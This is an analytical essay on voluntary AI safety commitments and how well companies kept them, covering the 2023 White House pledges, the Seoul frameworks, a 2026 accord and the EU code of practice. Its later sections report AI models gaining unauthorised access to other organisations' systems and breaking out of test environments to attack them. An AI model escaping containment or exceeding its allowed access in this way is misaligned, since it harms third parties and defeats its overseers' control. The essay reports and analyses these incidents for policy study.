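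Officials changed one clause for the companies that signed in September. It limits some of the commitments to particular models. In the July text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, these are models more powerful than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4 as one example. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, they are models more powerful than the company's own best. If a smaller developer released a model that beat its previous one but not GPT-4, these commitments would not apply to it under the July wording, but under the September wording the developer would have to test the model and publish a report on it.

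Few of the commitments are specific enough for an outsider to say with confidence that a company has broken them. Companies said they would "work toward" sharing information about risks and "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams. They made more specific promises to publish a report on every significant new model in scope, including the safety evaluations they had carried out, and to limit access to a model's weights to staff whose jobs require it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

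In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities but not to act on the results in any particular way, such as by delaying a release. The companies also did not agree on when to publish a model's weights. Meta had already released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, and most of the others were more reluctant to do so. A text that all seven would sign could hardly settle when to publish weights, much as Manzini's model of industry bargaining would predict.

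No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reports that Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said the government would "use every lever" it had to enforce them, but also that legislation was necessary. The companies agreed to outside testing without settling who would do it. The only concrete plan was for some to submit their systems to hackers at a convention in Las Vegas that August. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, worried that large firms would shape the rules to their own advantage while newcomers had no say. That would be a serious problem if the rules burdened newcomers much, but the later record suggests that they did not.

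### A check after one year

In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined how well the original signatories had kept their commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI developers' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most of them, but often in weak ways.

Stein-Perlman's main example was bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report faults. The companies had promised either to offer bounties or to include AI systems in their existing programmes. Google, Microsoft and Meta did so but excluded important problems, such as tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether, which he counted as a failure.

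The commitments also listed a model's ability to copy itself as a danger to test for. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this, though Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week. The signatories had not promised to test for any particular length of time, so this was consistent with the text.

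MIT Technology Review carried out its own review for the same anniversary, questioning all seven companies and getting replies from all but Inflection. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), companies were testing their models more and doing more to label AI-generated content, but it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

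It was unclear from the start whether the commitments changed what companies did. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* observed at the time that companies might already be following most of the terms. One early result is hard to interpret for the same reason. The signatories promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. They can't have planned it from scratch in five days, so either the talks with the White House prompted the forum before anyone signed, or the companies promised something they already intended to do.

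### Scoring 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each of which quotes the text. For example, it splits the commitment on protecting model weights into three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who has access.

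The researchers searched the 16 signatories' own publications up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise, including when the researchers found nothing.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final scores are 1s, so two people who each guessed 1 half the time would have agreed on about half the scores. The team blames most of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

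Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average is given as 54% in the conference version of the paper and 52% in the abstract on the journal's web page.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The researchers give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir is scored inconsistently. It is among the 11 companies with no points for this commitment in the text, but has all three points in the table of scores. The average is 17% if Palantir gets zero and 23% if it gets full marks.

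These percentages measure what companies disclosed, not whether they complied. Apart from promising to publish reports on their models, the companies never agreed to document what they did, and a firm may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. A score of 0 can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it.

The scores can also be too generous. Half of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, yet they received all four points for labelling such content. Each of the 16 companies received a point for belonging to a forum because it had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Each received another for describing what its models can do, which any seller would do anyway. So a company with no audio or image models would start with 6 of the 30 points, or 20%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful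 step even when the company's other actions undercut it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

The companies would have scored even higher if they had assessed themselves. Meta says it met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that a company had not already made public. Salesforce credited itself for its bug bounty but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Without a monitoring body to rule on such claims, a company can keep its own interpretation of the commitments.

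### Original signatories and latecomers

Comparing the scores of the July and September signatories gives a rough test of joint drafting. Both groups accepted nearly the same terms, which were neither legally binding nor monitored, and the main difference is that the July group could influence the wording. The comparison therefore meets more of the conditions for a fair test than the European cases did. The table shows each group's average score on each commitment, calculated from the individual scores that Wang and colleagues published.

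| Commitment | July 2023 signatories (7) | September 2023 signatories (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 57% | 21% |
| Share information about risks | 75% | 38% |
| Protect model weights | 38% | 13% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 71% | 6% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 97% |
| Publish reports on models | 76% | 61% |
| Research risks to society | 71% | 41% |
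| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| All 30 indicators | 69% | 45% |

The July group did better on every commitment, and by 24 percentage points overall. We would expect this if helping to write a text makes companies take it more seriously. But the companies in the two groups were very different, and the White House had chosen them.

The July group consisted mostly of the developers with the most capable models. Such companies have their own reasons to test for dangerous abilities, protect their model weights and pay people to find faults, whether or not they have signed a commitment. Some of the September signatories largely do not develop models, and Wang and colleagues note that a promise to protect weights makes little sense for them. The researchers think the groups differed more because the commitments fitted the July companies' existing business better than because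 those companies had more time to publish documents. Both groups had more than 15 months.

The companies also differ in size, and a larger company has more staff to write the documents that earn points. But size matters less than being at the frontier. Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%, although both are far larger than Anthropic and OpenAI. Apple, however, had only five months between signing and the end of the search.

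Small developers that train their own models offer a closer comparison. Inflection signed in July and scored 37%. Cohere and Stability AI signed in September and scored 43% and 37%. Inflection's place among the original seven gave it no visible advantage. The sample is tiny, and Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. But without Inflection, the July group has the same members as the Frontier Model Forum did at the end of 2024, so nobody can separate the effect of drafting the commitments from that of building frontier models or belonging to the forum. The six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Members also received a point for the forum itself, which the researchers accepted as evidence of sharing information on risks.

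Joint drafting may also have contributed to the gap by letting the July companies help write terms that matched what they already did, so that they scored well without changing anything. A high score in this study could therefore reflect a sense of ownership, well-tailored terms or undemanding ones.

The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role, and require companies to report what they have done, for instance after six months. They think a separate set of 2024 White House commitments, on sexual images made or shared without consent, followed some of this advice. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the 2023 commitments.

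### Frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Wang and colleagues list them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Unlike the White House signatories, several were from countries outside North America, including China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

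Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not stay below them would not develop or deploy the model. The shared text sets no thresholds, so each company alone writes the terms that would constrain it.

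Anyone could check the promise to publish, because it had a date and a visible result. About ten of the 16 companies had published a framework when the Paris summit opened, counting a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the companies signed in Seoul, and Naver published after Seoul but before the rest. OpenAI nevertheless counted its framework as progress. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which it prepared for the Paris summit, opens its account of frontier risk with that framework, published in December 2023.

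The other six frameworks, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, all appeared in February 2025. Companies that had published nothing for years are unlikely to have finished their documents in the same few days by chance. The timing is probably the clearest sign of additionality in any of the three arrangements, although it does not show that the companies built or released models differently. It also suggests that a precise promise with a public deadline can work without a monitoring body if anyone can check online whether it was kept.

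The deadline had less effect on what the frameworks contained. xAI's draft covered only future models that it was not yet developing. The company promised a revised version within three months but took about six. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty. Williams and Freund counted 12 frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic's. If that count is complete, at least four of the 16 signatories still had no comparable framework a year after the deadline, and more than four if any of the 12 belonged to a company that had not signed in Seoul.

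Companies and their critics have also argued over whether developers owe the public a safety report with each new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a first, short safety document for it several weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a report and published one the following month.

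None of these companies had to admit breaking a promise. The White House commitments that OpenAI and Google signed in July 2023 call for reports only on "significant" public releases of models beyond the industry frontier, and each company decides which of its releases qualify. Signatories in Seoul promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Because no monitoring body could rule on whether an experimental release counts, the argument took place in newspapers and open letters, and companies could wait for attention to move on.

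The frameworks have kept changing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they cannot contain. But each company sets the thresholds that the Seoul promise refers to, so a company can rewrite them and still formally comply. Since January 2026 California law has also required the largest developers to publish a framework, which makes it harder to attribute any framework published or maintained since then to the voluntary promise.

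### The White House accord of 2026

By September 2026 the chance of binding federal rules looked smaller than in 2023. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relies on reporting by Semafor, says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed concerns about AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson when they sat together at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about principles that the main AI companies could agree on. He reportedly shared a draft with other executives before they met President Trump on 29 September, and Huang helped bring companies on board.

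Trump signed the text that day with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is unclear who wrote the draft, how much the other companies changed it, or whether officials changed it at all. If the account is right, the process took about a week, and the accord is closer to a unilateral commitment with a president's signature than to a bargain between government and industry. Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Terms that every company can accept make it easier to get every signature, but they are a drawback if the aim is to change what companies do.

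The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
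- An internal team will check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

Most of the accord concerns procedures, as the codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did. A company could have all four layers in place and still release a dangerous model, because it has not promised to withhold one. The exception is the promise that models will not break into other systems, which is a result that people could check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes recent failures that this promise covers. It notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised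 access to other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These companies had strong reasons to tighten their controls whether or not they signed, so better controls in 2027 would be weak evidence that the accord worked.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later, and said they would carry them out regardless. In 2023, by contrast, the White House presented voluntary commitments as a stopgap while it worked with Congress on a law.

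The external auditor is the main advance on the earlier arrangements. In 2024 Chris Painter of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that "we're going to need external assessments with teeth". The accord provides for external assessments, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company picks its own, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

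Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, argues that this leaves a serious gap. The text does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, or assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but her point holds. For example, nothing in the accord would settle whether Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and also its business partner, is independent enough to serve as Anthropic's external auditor.

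The four layers also do not require a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the public learns the results only if the company chooses to release them. Wang and colleagues identified the same weakness in the 2023 commitments. As with embedded evaluators, a breach that the auditor notices does not damage the company's reputation unless outsiders hear of it.

### Deadlines for the accord

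Five days after the signing, Trump announced an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring describes the group's task as coordination and consultation with companies, consumers and others, not as checking whether signatories keep their promises.

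The administration followed up on 3 December 2026, when members of the task force met the signatories and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) lists these dates from a White House statement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls them official deadlines for four central goals of a non-binding accord.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
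| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for the independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, most of which had no deadline. Outsiders should be able to tell in January whether each company has named an auditor, just as they could tell in February 2025 which companies had published a framework. If the frameworks are a guide, most of the companies will name an auditor, some of them in the last few days before the deadline.

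The dates cover only implementation. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December has implemented that step, but nobody will know for months whether the audit finds anything or whether the company acts on it. The order of the steps is also odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An early auditor might help a company write good standards, but it would then be judging its own advice, one of the conflicts Desai warns about. The commitment on the board committee has the weakest wording, since companies only "aim" to hold its meeting in time.

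Some companies would have to do more than others to meet the deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to let in independent evaluators, so hiring an external auditor by the end of December would add little to what they had promised. The step may be newer for Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

In early December 2026, neither of the accord's deadlines had passed, so there was no compliance record to judge. Meta's record will eventually provide a limited test of whether helping to draft an agreement makes a company more committed to it. Meta's chief executive reportedly circulated the draft, so if the theory is right, Meta should carry out the accord at least as thoroughly as the other companies. Missed deadlines at Meta would count against the theory, although one company's record could not settle the question.

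### Government vetting before release

In June 2026 Trump also ordered officials to set up a more direct check, a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before developers release them. Crowell & Moring think he was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of those models, and see the accord as a step in the other direction, towards self-regulation.

The government does not appear to have published the framework for this vetting. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who drafted it, which models it covers, what the examiners look for or what happens when they find a problem. It is also unclear how many companies take part, and the public record does not show whether a developer submits all of its models or none.

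Such a system could still influence developers more than the public promises have. Government examiners who test a model themselves do not have to rely on what its developer chooses to report. As a small precedent, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government in the scores for 2023, because they had signed agreements that let a federal institute test their models directly. If officials find a fault, they can press the company in private, and a developer that wants federal contracts has reason to listen.

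Secrecy removes pressure from customers and journalists, because they can't react to test results they never see. It also lets officials decide, without outsiders knowing, that a model is too valuable to delay. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model helps hackers could itself help hackers. But the government could publish the list of participating companies, the number of models it has examined and how often developers made changes as a result, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

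## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The pledges that developers made at the White House and in Seoul were not backed by law. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets binding duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and run products such as chatbots. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. Companies can therefore sign terms they had a chance to influence, while a regulator that can fine them checks what they do.

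### Duties in the law, methods in the code

Every company that supplies a model, which the Act calls a provider, must document its models, have a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce the chance of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or AI acting outside human control.

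Legislators kept the AI Act's wording broad, with phrases such as "state-of-the-art" measures, so that it would not go out of date. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but can take years. The code provided that detail in eleven months. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models.

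A company that declines to sign the code must still meet all its obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code says that such a company must show compliance by other means. A signatory that departs from the code has not necessarily broken the law, but it loses its simplest way to show compliance.

This arrangement makes the effect of joint drafting harder to isolate, since signatories who implement the code well may do so because they feel some ownership of it or because they fear enforcement under the AI Act.

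### Who held the pen

The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these providers, began drafting in September 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to write the text. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments commented on successive versions in workshops and in writing, though Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, puts the number at nearly 1,000. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, after missing a deadline in May.

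Companies therefore had less control over the text than over the pledges in England's Responsibility Deal. The process was closer to the one for the earlier salt targets, which an agency set after consulting the food industry. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders".

Some participants may have had better access than others. According to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted the Parliament on significant changes to it.

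### What changed between the drafts

Several changes affected how much outsiders can learn about the signatories. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, left out key performance indicators, figures that track how well a company carries out a commitment. Its drafters strengthened the reporting commitments instead and told participants not to expect indicators in the final version. An indicator such as the share of new models that outsiders had tested before release would have allowed yearly comparisons like those made under the EU's hate speech code.

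The third draft made independent assessment of the most advanced models a separate commitment, with an exemption for models that were safe enough. The final text moved it into the rules on model evaluation. A company can skip it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exemption is practical because few organisations can do this work, but it also lets a company go without outside assessment because its own search failed.

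Earlier drafts also contained provisions on whistleblowers. The final text refers only to the existing EU whistleblower directive, which Soder and Prović think would probably not protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The members of parliament alleged that the Commission had also let provisions on public transparency be removed at the last minute, and that the final text was weaker on assessing and reducing risk. One of them, Brando Benifei, said that providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, still called the final version too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act.

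We would expect these changes if companies had used the consultation to bargain the terms down, but the text alone does not show who asked for each one. The drafters may have decided on their own that a code explaining a law should not add whistleblower protections that the law does not contain. Some changes made the code easier to comply with without reducing what companies had to do. For instance, the third draft introduced a standard form for recording all the required information about a model in one place.

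Even after the cuts, the code is more demanding than the Seoul commitments. It specifies which risks a company must test for, when during a model's development to test for them, and how to document the results. One reason may be that the drafters did not need every company's signature, since the Act covers companies such as Meta whether or not they sign the code. A voluntary pledge covers only the firms that accept it, which gives the most reluctant firm a lot of influence over the terms.

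### Who signed and who refused

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Major Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

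Meta and xAI had both signed the Seoul commitments, which nobody was assigned to check, and Meta had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. This fits the idea that companies promise more freely when nobody can hold them to it. However, both companies objected partly to terms that the earlier pledges did not contain, especially on copyright, so the presence of a regulator may not explain their decisions.

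The list has also shrunk, from 28 full signatories in April 2026 to 21 by September, according to the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Eight little-known organisations, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and one had been added. The page gives no reasons. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed organisations that do not supply general-purpose models. The reason matters for comparisons between signatories and other companies, because dropping the weakest members from a list raises the average of those that remain.

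### What a signature buys

According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, which makes its decisions more predictable and reduces their paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

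That accusation is too strong, since Meta declined to sign and still operates in Europe, but companies do have an incentive to sign. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm agrees to cut pollution voluntarily because a law might follow if talks fail. In the EU the law already exists, so a company chooses between two ways of complying with it. It will sign if following the code costs less than proving compliance by its own method, including the cost of arguing with the regulator about whether that method is good enough.

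The Act also changes what a company loses by breaking its word. The earlier condition for keeping a promise compared the gain from a breach, G, with the lasting loss of trust, L, the chance of detection, q, and the weight on the future, δ. Suppose the company also faces a one-off fine F in the next period, and a detected breach leads to that fine with probability r. The company then keeps its promise if:

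G ≤ q × (δL/(1−δ) + δrF)

With G at 10, L at 4 and δ at 0.6, the loss of trust was worth only 6, so even certain detection was not enough to make the company keep its promise. If a fine of 20 always follows detection, the total loss rises to 18, and the company keeps its promise when the chance of detection is at least 56%. If only one detected breach in four leads to a fine, the total loss is 9, and the company breaks its promise even when detection is certain.

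The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with the $1 million per violation that California can seek. The European fines should deter companies much more, provided they believe the Commission would impose them.

Fines are for breaching the Act, so they apply to Meta, which did not sign the code, as much as to Google, which did. They could make every provider more careful without making signatories more careful than the rest. Any extra effect of signing would have to come from the promise itself, the code's clearer instructions or closer contact with the AI Office.

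### Who checks

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

During that year the office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as its preferred tool and says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. This is the regulator's own summary, without figures or a description of what any company changed.

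Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, examine models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, issue fines and have a model taken off the market. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. It has also opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which partly replace the provisions that the drafters dropped but do not protect American employees from dismissal.

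Signatories also have their own taskforce. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that the AI Office chairs it, most signatories have joined, and it can comment on draft guidance. It therefore gives companies that signed the code a way to keep influencing how it is interpreted, which companies that did not sign lack.

The results so far do not suggest that companies are using the forum to loosen the terms. At the forum's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office told members that they could rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. These clauses let a company argue that its model adds little danger because similar models are already available. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards unless a rival releases a riskier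 system relies on similar reasoning. OpenAI decides when such a clause applies in the United States, but a European regulator can now reject its argument.

The AI Office is still working out what other terms mean. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to say who is responsible for managing risk. In October 2026, more than a year after companies had signed it, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which aims to explain how to interpret it. Until then, two signatories could have read the commitment differently and each believed that it complied.

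### What companies have done so far

Companies had begun to describe their compliance before the powers took effect. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July that OpenAI had explained how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. As with the frameworks that several companies published just before the Paris summit, the timing suggests the deadline mattered, but it does not show whether OpenAI changed its practices or only described them in the code's terms.

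The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Virkkunen as saying that some providers did not receive this set because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The other set covered copyright and went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

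Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the code, so signing did not exempt a company from formal questions. But the requests are a poor measure of who complied, because the Commission left out some companies it already knew well and has not published the list.

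The Commission sent guidance with the requests on how outsiders should evaluate a model. Virkkunen has since described testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. This sounds stricter than the code, which allows exemptions. If the Commission enforces the stricter reading, the concessions the companies won during drafting will be worth less than they expected.

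### Incidents at two signatories

The code's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, says that the AI Office requested more information because it found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

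Both companies had filed the incident reports that the rules require. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company can hardly report an incident it has not noticed, so a regulator could still be badly informed even if every company followed the reporting rules fully.

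A few days before Virkkunen made these remarks, the Commission had sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred, how far they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, possibly as late as January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, because it exempts some research.

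The two companies in trouble had both signed the code, but this does not show that signing fails to make companies safer. Both are among the developers with the most capable models, and both disclosed what happened. Virkkunen said that other companies had had incidents too. A count of known incidents would favour companies that looked less hard for them or disclosed less.

### Signatories and others under the same law

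The closest thing to an independent comparison concerns summaries of training data, which the Act requires from every provider, whether or not it signed the code. The Commission supplies a standard template. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the summaries that developers had published by early 2026. They found only five to review, of which four passed. In January, Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* had already found no summaries from Google, Mistral or OpenAI, although all three had released models since the duty began.

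| Developer | Signed the code | Summary of training data, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | None |
| Mistral AI | Yes | None in January |
| OpenAI | Yes | None |
| Microsoft | Yes | Published for its Phi model, failed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | None |
| Hugging Face | Not on the list | Published for its SmolLM model, passed |
| Swiss AI | Not on the list | Published for its Apertus model, passed with top grades |

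The signatories did worse on this measure, the opposite of what ownership theory predicts, but the comparison is clearly flawed. Hugging Face and Swiss AI develop open models and had less reason to hide their data, while Google and OpenAI face competitors and possible copyright lawsuits. The researchers could also grade only developers that had published something, so the table leaves out many non-signatories that had published nothing.

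The summaries are also required by the Act, not the code, so the table cannot show whether signatories followed the code. It does show that several signatories left a related legal duty undone while nobody could fine them, so signing did not make them careful about the Act in general.

### Data for a fair test

A better comparison would follow the same companies over time, starting before July 2025, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks and would score well whether or not they signed. Most of the other evidence exists, but outsiders cannot see it.

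| Evidence | What it could show | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| List of signatories | Who promised to follow which chapters | Yes, without reasons for departures |
| Summaries of training data | Whether companies meet a duty that applies to all | Yes, where companies have published them |
| Safety frameworks and model reports | What each company tested and decided | Companies send them to the AI Office and publish some versions |
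| Model documentation | Whether records are complete | No, authorities must ask for it |
| Incident reports | How often things go wrong and how soon companies say so | No, apart from what companies disclose |
| Replies to information requests | How signatories and others answered the same questions | No |

Even the AI Office's evidence may be weak. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign and research groups and several academics argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as how much computing power they used or how their models performed in tests.

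Researchers could compare when companies implemented the code with when enforcement began. On 2 August 2026, companies began to face the risk of a fine, while the code and its signatories stayed largely the same. If companies did most of the work well before that date, their promise to follow the code or the instructions in it probably mattered. If they did it just before or after, the threat of enforcement is a better explanation, although they could also have been preparing for a deadline they had known about for years.

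xAI offers another comparison, because it promised to follow one chapter and not the others. If signing matters, xAI should be closer to Google and OpenAI on safety than on copyright. But xAI chose the chapter that it already agreed with, so a gap might only reflect its preferences.

Neither comparison would isolate the effect of drafting, because companies that later refused to sign could also take part in the consultation. To test that effect, researchers would need to know which companies proposed which terms, and whether they carried out their own proposals more fully than those of other participants.

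The safety chapter covers too few companies for a reliable comparison between signatories and non-signatories, and better data cannot fix that. The drafters expected it to cover between 5 and 15 providers at any time. Suppose it covers ten, of which seven signed, and that six of the signatories and one of the others comply fully. The compliance rates would be 86% and 33%, but if the seven compliant companies were scattered at random among the ten, signatories would do at least that well about 18% of the time.
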